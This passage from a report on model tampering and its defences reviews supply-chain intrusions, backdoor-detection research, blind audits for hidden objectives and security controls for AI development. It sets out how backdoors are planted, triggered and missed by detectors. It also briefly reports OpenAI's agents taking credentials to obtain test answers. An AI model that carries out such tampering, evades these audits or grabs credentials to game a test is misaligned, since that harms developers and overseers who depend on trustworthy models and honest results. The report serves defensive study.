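One reading of these cases is that attackers mostly want credentials and computing power, and have little interest in models. Seven of the eleven cases fit this reading. The three exceptions among the confirmed intrusions are Mercor, where Lapsus$ wanted data for extortion, and the two attacks by OpenAI's agents, which took credentials only to get test answers. The DeepSeek claim is the only case where the aim was to change a model.

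The attackers' other activities also support this view. NSFOCUS describes TeamPCP as a criminal group that steals data, deploys ransomware and mines cryptocurrency. Stolen access to AI services is also easy to sell. Business Standard reports that Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found intermediaries reselling it at a steep discount, and that some victims ran up millions of dollars in charges before they noticed. A backdoor in a company's model is much harder to sell, since the buyer would still have to deliver the trigger.

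A stolen key that lets a thief rent computers at the victim's expense may also let the thief change the victim's training data or saved weights. CloudSEK, a security company, points out that copied credentials can remain usable for weeks or months unless someone replaces them. The LiteLLM malware shows what the thieves collected on the first day, but little is publicly known about who later bought or used what they took.

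As with insiders, theft is easier to discover than tampering. The "No" entries in the table therefore mean only that nobody has shown that a model was altered. In most of these cases, there is no public sign that anyone compared the victims' models with earlier copies.

The view is well supported for criminals who attack thousands of companies at once, because they need something they can collect automatically and sell quickly. These cases are much weaker evidence about a state that wants to corrupt one particular model. Such an attacker would have good reason to avoid popular packages that security firms watch closely, and could buy a suitable credential from someone who had already stolen it.

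## Tests of methods for finding a planted weakness

A developer who suspects tampering but has no trustworthy earlier copy of a model has to search the model itself for signs of it. Researchers test methods for doing this by planting backdoors or other hidden behaviours in models and counting how many the methods find.

### When a defence acts and what it examines

*The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences against backdoors. It classifies the defences by when they act and by whether they examine inputs, weights or internal activity (the numbers a model computes between its input and its output). Audits of language models also examine behaviour, such as the opinions a model expresses.

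| Stage | What the defender can examine | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data | Filter out suspicious examples | Under 5%, including methods that combine stages |
| During training | Data, internal activity, weights | Drop examples that cause unusual activity | 33% |
| After training | Internal activity, weights, behaviour | Search for an input that acts as a trigger | Nearly 60% |

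Abad and colleagues argue that researchers neglect the earlier stages, when a defender could still prevent the backdoor. But someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter, and someone who fine-tunes a closed model through its provider cannot inspect the weights.

### Unusual activity inside the model

A poisoned image and a clean one can have the same label for different reasons. The clean image activates units that respond to, say, the shape of a road sign, while the poisoned one activates units that respond to the trigger. Spectral Signatures, a defence from 2018, looks for this difference in five steps:

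1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record their activity in a late layer.
3. Find the direction along which these examples differ most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

Suppose 90 clean examples have values of −1 or 1 along this direction, averaging zero, and 10 poisoned examples have a value of 6. The overall average is 0.6. No clean example scores more than 1.6² = 2.56, while each poisoned one scores 5.4² = 29.16, so removing the ten highest-scoring examples removes all the poisoned ones.

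The method works only if the poisoned examples are a distinct minority among those with the same label. With 10 clean examples and 90 poisoned ones, the average would be 5.4. The poisoned examples would score 0.36 and the clean ones at least 19, so the method would delete the clean examples.

This may partly explain a result from Abad and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels. After Spectral Signatures was applied, the average attack success rate was 41% when 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, and 95% when 20% were. Each label covers 1% of the images, so if the attacker gives every poisoned image the same label, 20% poisoning means they outnumber the clean images with that label by at least 20 to 1. However, more poison also makes the attack stronger.

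Poisoned examples may not form a separate group even when they are rare. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned images formed an isolated group in an image network that had already learned from clean images, but were mixed in with the clean images in one that started from random weights.

Their own defence acts during training and uses a different property of poison, the simplicity of the trigger. They add a short side branch to the network, which learns the trigger early, while the deeper main network learns the more complex features of clean images. Extra terms in the loss encourage the two to learn different features. After training, the developer discards the side branch and the backdoor with it. This works only if the trigger is easier to learn than the real task, which is less certain for complex triggers.

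According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), adding the trigger to a harmful request makes a language model's internal activity resemble its activity on harmless requests. A detector that looks for departures from harmless activity could therefore miss the triggered request. Comparing the same request with and without the trigger would show the change, but the defender would need to know the trigger already.

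### Reconstructing a trigger

A defender who has no poisoned examples can search for an input that acts like a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for image classifiers, looks for one small change t that gives every clean image the same label y. It minimises

(average loss on the images x + t, when their label is y) + λ · (size of t),

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and each step adjusts t instead. The defender repeats it for every label. Making any image pass for an ordinary label usually takes a large change. For a label with a backdoor, something close to the trigger is enough, so an unusually small t is suspicious.

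In the toy spam filter with the edited weight, "prize" has a weight of 1.39 and the rare word has a weight of −20. To get a message containing "prize" past the filter, the search can remove "prize" entirely or add 0.07 of the rare word. The search allows fractions of a word, although real messages can't contain them, and the tiny amount needed reveals the backdoor.

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small and on the same change working for every input. Abad and colleagues poisoned 10 models to test Neural Cleanse and two other detectors. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks across different types of network but missed successful Narcissus attacks, which leave the poisoned images correctly labeled.

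Language models are harder to search because they have no short list of labels and because prompts are made of whole tokens, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are also about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

### Microsoft's scanner

At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by getting models to reproduce their own poisoned training data. Their scanner has four steps:

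1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it continue, with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often repeat poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Group similar outputs and extract strings that recur in at least a third of a group.
3. Cut the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model.
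4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is

L = γ · (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + δ · (entropy of the output) + ζ · (log-probability of the usual answer),

averaged over several prompts, with γ, δ and ζ as fixed weightings. Attention measures how much one token influences the processing of another. Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero if the next token is certain, and about 3.0 if 20 tokens are equally likely. A trigger tends to lower all three terms, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, gives a more predictable answer, and abandons its usual one.

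In the main test, the backdoor made models repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%). The table compares the scanner with BAIT, which reconstructs the planted output, and ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in the prompt.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
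| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |

The comparison with BAIT may not be exact. Its percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the table lists one fewer model in each group.

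The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing this test. The five misses occurred mainly because the trigger was not among the extracted strings or not among the ten best candidates.

In a harder test, the backdoor made six models write insecure code. The scanner flagged five of them. It flagged one of the five because of a candidate trigger that did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Text other than the exact trigger often activates a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the fixed-sentence backdoor about half the time, so reconstructing part of a trigger can be enough to detect a backdoor.

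Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final step of the code test counted security flaws, so the defender had to suspect insecure code in advance. Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

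A trigger defined by meaning may leave no recurring string to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test did not use Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the same idea but uses many sampling settings and starts from the user marker. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

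### Reading a hidden state

A linear probe is a simple test of a model's internal activity at one layer. Like the toy spam filter, it calculates a weighted sum and raises an alarm if the sum is above a threshold, but its inputs are the numbers at that layer. To build a probe, a defender can collect pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the model is about to do something harmful, and average the activity for each side. The difference between the two averages gives the probe's weights.

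Suppose the layer's activity consists of two numbers, which average (2, 1) when the model is about to misbehave and (0, 1) when it is not. The weights are the difference between these averages, (2, 0), so the averages score 4 and 0, and the threshold can be 2. A new prompt with activity (1.8, 5) scores 3.6 and raises the alarm, while one with (0.1, −3) scores 0.2 and does not. The probe works only if the state shows up along roughly the same direction in new prompts as in the defender's pairs.

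*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on deliberately backdoored models have reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Some of these probes used general prompt pairs with no information about the trigger. But the paper warns that the result may not hold for another model family or for a backdoor designed with the probe in mind.

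Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes require prompts that activate the backdoor, and that a defender does not have such prompts. The objection is strong when a probe is used to inspect a model before release, because the probe has nothing to detect until a prompt contains the trigger. It is weaker when a probe monitors a model in use, because the attacker then supplies the trigger.

A defender who can detect a trigger may still be unable to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing certain other features did suppress the change.

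### Removing a backdoor by adding another

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) removed backdoors without finding their triggers. The defender first plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. If the two backdoors rely on similar changes inside the model, this training also weakens the original one.

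The researchers measured these changes as the difference between a model's activity with and without a trigger. In the middle and later layers, the directions of change had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for similar kinds of trigger and 0.6 to 0.8 for different kinds. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with backdoors that made the models answer harmful requests. The trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. Across the nine combinations of model and trigger, cleaning a finished model cut the attack success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. The table compares attack success rates on Llama.

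| Defence | Random string | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Removing the smallest of the added weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Storing weights in 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

CROW and BEEAR are earlier removal methods that adjust a model's internal activity. BEEAR did well against the random string, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left Llama's scores slightly higher. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of quality, although Mistral's scores fell by about a tenth when they cleaned the finished model.

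The method has no false-alarm rate, because the defender applies it without deciding whether a backdoor exists. But the defender must guess the attacker's aim, since a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users barely weakened one that unlocked harmful answers. Planting several dummies might cover more aims but could lower quality further. The researchers report single runs and did not test an attacker who knew about the defence.

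### Why published scores may not carry over

Abad and colleagues found that most papers test defences under easy conditions. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used the much larger ImageNet. Most triggers were visible marks, and the five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run. Abad and colleagues also write in the review's introduction that researchers almost never test against an attacker who knows the defence, but by their own count 58% of the papers consider one.

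Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences against five attacks in more than 3,000 experiments and found that some defences that worked well on one dataset failed on another. On ImageNet, only Metasift both stopped the attacks and kept the model useful, with attack success of at most 1% and accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, models trained with Metasift averaged only about 13% accuracy, even when the data contained no poison. NAD, one of the best defences on the two smaller datasets, severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

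When the team repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a published result from a single run may be due to luck.

Abad and colleagues ran all the defences with their default settings, which they admit probably understates what some could do. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has little basis for choosing better settings. The experiments covered only images, though there is similar evidence for language models. BAIT and ICLScan both detected fewer of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models than you would expect from their original papers.

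### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the investigators do not know what someone has planted in the model. Anthropic ran one in March 2025, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the search to an AI agent, which made it practical to repeat an audit hundreds of times.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, and trained each model not to confess by one of two methods, which produced 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. In each audit, it could write up to 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

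| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's reply, having it write the user's turn, or having it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last of these requires access to the model's internals. For models trained on documents and given the simpler training against confession, the five tested tools that required such access raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations.

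The weights may be more useful to an auditor than these results suggest. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes underused a good tool or could not separate useful evidence from noise. A stronger agent or a human specialist might do better. None of the tools included the training data, so the experiment does not show how much it would help. Some customers would also lack the tools that worked best, because many hosted services do not let users bypass the chat format or write the beginning of the model's reply.

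Success also depended heavily on which behaviour had been planted. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Many of these behaviours appear in normal conversation, so a backdoor with a secret trigger would probably be harder to find by asking questions.

An audit's success can depend as much on how researchers planted the behaviour as on the skill of the search. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* found over 80% of the behaviours planted with documents, but gave much smaller gains on those planted with demonstrations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often models mentioned their planted biases in their written reasoning and the success of audits that used no internal access. Finding a bias that a model mentions is weak evidence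 that the same audit would find one that it does not mention.

Real attackers have no reason to plant weaknesses that resemble the ones in these tests. Researchers choose behaviours that they can define and score, and they check that the planting worked. Undiscovered real backdoors cannot be included in a test, so nobody knows how many the methods would miss. Some may be impossible to find efficiently, as the cryptographic proofs show, and the malicious (A)iSpy extension got past both malware scanners and data filters.

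### How many alarms would be false

Even a good detection rate can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a public platform has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models:

- 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 95 of them;
- 99,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 999 of them.

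The platform would get about 10 false alarms for each true one, and a flagged model would have a 95/1,094, or about 9%, chance of having a backdoor. This result depends heavily on the share of models that have backdoors, which nobody knows. If a developer scanned only models from suspicious sources, and 1 in 10 of those had a backdoor, there would be about 10 true alarms for each false one.

A second scanner with the same error rates would reduce the 999 false alarms to about 10 and keep 90 of the 95 true alarms, if the two scanners made unrelated mistakes. Two scanners that both relied on memorised training data would probably miss many of the same backdoors.

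The problem is worse for a probe that checks every prompt. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, a probe that detects 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts would raise about 1,050 false alarms for every trigger it catches.

These calculations require a reliable false-alarm rate, but the published tests are too small to provide one. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner flags fewer than 1% of clean models, researchers would have to run it on about 300 of them without a false alarm, and Microsoft's team used 13. Their scanner does report the suspected trigger as well as a score. An engineer can add that text to a few prompts and see whether the model misbehaves, which makes a false alarm much easier to dismiss than one from a scanner that gives only a score.

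## Protecting the development environment

Scanners that search a finished model for damage miss some of it. A developer can also try to keep attackers away from the data, code and weights, or to make sure that any change leaves a trace. Each of these controls stops only some attacks.

### Limiting what one person can do

Least-privilege access means giving people and programs only the permissions their work requires. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM carried out to test their clients' security. The attacks relied on valid credentials, such as a password that a data scientist had left in a file. On Amazon's machine learning service, the attacker's next step depended on the credentials' permissions.

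| Attack | Smallest permission needed |
|---|---|
| Copy a model | Read the stored files and the list of models |
| Replace a model file with one that runs the attacker's code | Write to the stored files and read the list of models |
| Run a program on a machine used for development | Administer the whole service |

Read-only credentials were therefore enough for theft but not for tampering. Someone who only evaluates models does not need write access to storage, and without it, a thief who steals their credentials cannot replace a model. But a permission can allow more than it appears to. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker could only change a code repository, but a machine in the training environment fetched and ran the altered code, which gave the attacker control of that machine too. Least privilege also does little against an engineer who needs write access to do their job.

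Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a thief has little time to use them. By contrast, the master key that LiteLLM exposed in May 2026 still worked 136 days later. Expiry does not stop an attacker who acts immediately, or one who controls a machine that keeps receiving new credentials.

With two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second authorised person agrees. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily defended AI facilities, requires it for sensitive operations, especially those that involve protected models or the keys to them. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend it for changing datasets and data filters and for deploying models. The rule stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen account. It fails if the two people collude, if the second approves without checking the change, or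 if one attacker controls both accounts, as happened at LiteLLM in October. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder.

Screening can keep out applicants with a suspicious history, but employees can also develop grievances after they are hired. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine screening with monitoring. They sort staff into five tiers, with deeper checks and closer observation for people who have more access. At the top two tiers, the employer interviews the candidate and their references. According to the NIST catalogue of controls on which their draft builds, conflicts with coworkers and other signs of discontent often precede some kinds of insider crime, but using personnel records to look for them raises privacy concerns. Their draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

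### Separate zones and outbound traffic

If everyone works in one environment, an intruder who gets into any part of it can reach the training data. OWASP recommends separate areas for engineers who build applications, those who prepare data and those who train models, each with its own access rules. This limits how far an intruder can get, unless they compromise someone who works in the training area.

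Data from outside also needs its own area. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, it first goes to a staging area physically separate from internal systems. A dataset that attacks the software reading it, like the one used against Hugging Face, would then compromise only a machine in the staging area. The data moves on after automated screening. Poisoned data that looks harmless can pass this screening, and according to the draft, even the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

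The draft is also inconsistent about human review. Its overview requires people to review all outside data before it leaves staging, but its detailed rules require review only for data that the automated detector has flagged or could not process, and they allow reviewers to check only a sample of that data. Under the detailed rules, nobody would review poisoned data that the detector missed.

Even a very accurate filter may not be enough. If it caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to publish about 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that those documents would make up only about three millionths of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filter catches them. This can show that someone has disabled or weakened the filter, but not whether it would catch a new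 kind of poison.

Limiting outbound traffic slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. If the machines that hold a 140-gigabyte model can send out only one megabyte per second, copying it takes 39 hours. At 10 kilobytes per second it takes 162 days, although the machines can still send roughly 2,500 tokens of text per second. The limit should be enforced in hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could change a software setting.

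This control is much better at preventing theft of weights than tampering. Attackers tamper by sending a poisoned example or an edited weight into the environment, and the training settings that the (A)iSpy extension stole fitted into only 14 bits. Blocking outbound connections completely is more useful against tampering, because it stops malware from sending out what it has found or receiving further commands.

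### Logs that reveal changes

An intruder who can edit the logs can erase the evidence of a break-in. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash (the short fingerprint also called a checksum) of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1).

When each log entry stores the hash of the previous one, changing entry 50 changes its hash, which no longer matches the value in entry 51. An attacker could hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, so the developer must regularly copy the latest one to a place the attacker cannot write to. Storage that prevents files from being changed once written gives similar protection.

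A tamper-evident log shows that someone has altered or deleted an entry, but it cannot show actions the system never recorded. It is also of little use if nobody reads it, as happened with Google's records of Linwei Ding's uploads.

### Hashes, signatures and loading

A hash reveals whether a file has changed, and a digital signature on the hash shows who vouched for it. Protecting a model in this way takes five steps:

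1. The developer calculates a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer hashes the manifest and signs the result with a private key.
3. The user obtains the developer's public key from a source that the attacker does not control, and uses it to check the signature.
4. The user hashes each downloaded file and compares the results with the manifest.
5. The user opens the files only if everything matches. The order is important because some files can run code as soon as they open.

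After honest training, the toy spam filter's weights are 1.39 for "prize" and 0 for the rare word, or 139 and 0 in hundredths. Let the hash be the remainder when the sum of these two numbers, ignoring minus signs, is divided by 51, which here is 37. To sign the weights, the developer raises the hash to the power of the private key, 11, and takes the remainder after dividing by 51, which is 7. Anyone can check this signature by raising it to the power of the public key, 3. The result, 343, leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 51, which matches the hash. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the private one from the public one.

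If an attacker sets the rare word's weight to −20 after the developer has signed the file, the sum becomes 2,139 and the hash becomes 48. The hash no longer matches the signature, so the user rejects the file. But if the attacker makes the same change before the developer signs, the developer's program hashes the altered file and produces the signature 27. The user's check then succeeds, because 27³ = 19,683 leaves a remainder of 48. The signature proves that someone with the developer's key signed this exact file, even though the file contains a backdoor. The signature would also be valid if the −20 had come from poisoned training data.

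The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) also explains in its guidance on AI supply chains that checksums and signatures do not cover changes made before publication. The malicious version of LiteLLM released in October had a valid signature because it was altered before it was published.

A developer can split the private key so that nobody can sign alone. In the toy example, one person could hold the number 30 and another 32. Their sum is 62, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 51. Either number alone is compatible with every possible key. The split enforces two-person approval mathematically, but both people may still unknowingly approve a file that contains a backdoor.

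OWASP points out that, besides its weights, a model needs settings, a vocabulary, a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and code to run it, and that changing any of these can alter its behaviour. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool that signs a manifest covering all of a model's files. The tool can use Sigstore, a service that gives a signer a short-lived certificate tied to an account and records it in a public log. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign, but the real owner may notice an unexpected signature in the log.

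Hashes can also protect datasets that are only lists of web addresses. If the publisher of the list records a hash of each picture, a developer who downloads the pictures later can discard any that have changed. This does not help if a picture was already poisoned when the publisher listed it.

### Provenance records and outside software

A provenance record can show how a file was made as well as who signed it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) sets rules for these records, and its build levels describe how hard it is to falsify a record of how source code became a finished program.

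| Build level | Requirement | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces a provenance record | A forged record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | A build that interferes with the service or obtains its signing key |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from them | Malicious source code, or a compromise of the service itself |

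A level 3 record helps only if the user checks it against the expected contents. In the October attack on LiteLLM, an accurate record would have named the attacker's lookalike repository, but the user's software would have had to check that name. The rules were also written for software builds, so meeting them does not show whether a training run used the right data or followed the right steps.

A developer pins a dependency by naming the exact version to install, preferably with its hash. Pinning the version stops an installer from automatically choosing a new malicious release, and pinning the hash stops an attacker from substituting a different file with the same name and version. Pinning does not help if the chosen version is already malicious. Old security flaws also remain until somebody updates the version, so a team that pins everything needs time to review updates.

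### Weight formats that cannot run code

A file in Python's pickle format, long a common way to store models, contains instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs these instructions, so it can run an attacker's program before the model processes any input. Hawkins relied on this when he replaced model files. A safetensors file contains only the weights and their names, types and dimensions. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited the format in 2023 and found no serious flaw that would let a file run code.

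PyTorch also has a setting that restricts what a pickle file can do when opened, by loading only the weights. In April 2025 a researcher disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run code despite this setting, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6. It is therefore safer to store weights in a format that contains no instructions than to rely on a program to ignore dangerous ones.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends non-executable formats wherever possible, because they rarely have significant drawbacks. But they prevent only attacks on the machine that opens the file. A safe format would store the toy filter's weight of −20 like any other number. Many models also come with separate code that users run, which can be unsafe even if the weight file is safe.

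### Hardware that shields data in use

Encryption can protect weights in storage and on a network, but a processor must decrypt them before computing with them. An administrator or intruder who controls the operating system could then read or change them in memory. Confidential computing prevents this: the processor encrypts part of its memory with a key that the operating system cannot obtain. In a process called attestation, the processor also hashes the code it loads into that memory and signs the hash. A developer can keep the key to the weights on a separate server and release it only to a machine whose attestation matches approved code.

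This protects against a dishonest cloud administrator or an intruder with full control of the operating system. It does not protect against poisoned data. Code with a hidden fault will also pass if the developer approved it, because its hash will match the expected one. Thiergart and colleagues describe another gap, in which an attacker extracts data by combining several permitted operations that would each be harmless alone.

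Three attacks published in 2025, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed how physical access weakens the protection. In each, the researchers put a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Battering RAM, which used about $50 worth of parts, could also feed old encrypted data back to the processor. TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000, worked on newer servers and recovered keys that Intel's chips use for attestation. Someone with such a key can produce a valid attestation for a machine that has no protection. TEE.fail also used stolen keys to defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips.

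Thiergart and colleagues explain that in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the AI chip's memory isolation and code checks depend on the protected environment of the server's main processor, so an attacker who breaks into that environment also weakens the AI chip's protections. They recommend chips that enforce the isolation themselves and resist physical tampering, but these can take years to develop. Manufacturers' security guarantees generally exclude physical attacks. Confidential computing is still useful against remote intruders, but a developer worried about staff at the data centre also needs locked racks and a rule that nobody works there alone.

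### RAND's five security levels

Developers need to decide which of these controls to adopt. RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for protecting a model's weights, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs, login with more than a password |
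| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people, few routes to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, SLSA level 3 for all software, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight layers |

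Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND also makes weaker claims about the higher levels. It describes a level 3 system as likely to stop the attackers it is designed for, but says only that a level 5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so.

The framework covers theft and explicitly leaves out tampering. Some of its measures, such as frequently comparing machines with a known-good configuration, help with both. But a company could follow it closely and still let every employee edit the training data, which the framework isn't designed to protect. Banerjee and Aarne argue that no comparable framework exists for tampering.

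Thiergart and colleagues partly fill this gap with their draft of March 2026, which covers level 5 and includes tampering with data and models. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so the first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The draft offers less to most developers, who are more likely to face criminals and disgruntled employees.

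RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 security was not yet possible. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a level 5 facility that developers could build with existing technology, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The two positions are compatible because the newer design is only for running finished models on fixed software with limited connections, whereas researchers who train models change the software and data constantly.

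*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies five similar levels to the techniques behind a model. Techniques are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal one in a conversation. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The report deals with theft, but the same division would also make it harder for a saboteur to learn how the whole pipeline works. However, it would leave fewer people able to notice a mistake or a malicious change. Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing work on data filters could produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few people who understand them.

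### Official guidance and law

Government guidance tends to cover tampering more directly than RAND's levels do, but in less detail. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners issued *AI Data Security* (2025), which covers protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), it identifies three main risks, which are weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (gradual change in the data a system receives). CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists digital signatures, provenance tracking and trusted infrastructure among its recommendations. The guidance is not binding, and *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, only encourages organisations to review it.

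The Australian guidance of October 2025 is also voluntary, and covers poisoned data, altered models and model files that run code. It cites research in which around 25% of organisations reported that someone had poisoned their AI data. That figure is hard to reconcile with the lack of confirmed public cases. Respondents may have counted ordinary bad data or suspected attacks, and most organisations would struggle to tell whether bad data had been planted deliberately.

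Security standards for the buildings and machines are still in development. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based partly on input from 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reviews the general standards that developers use instead, and lists sabotage and poisoning of training runs among the threats. NIST has since released a first public draft of recommendations, SP 800-239, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a July NIST workshop (2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for level 3, the level 5 draft and a government framework for AI data centres. ETSI, a European standards body, has a baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, which covers a system's whole life and addresses data poisoning.

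Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data and pre-trained components. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed this duty. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

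Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026, but the article does not specify which controls are adequate. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification and transfer.

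| Document | Binding? | Does it address tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's five levels | No | No, though some measures help |
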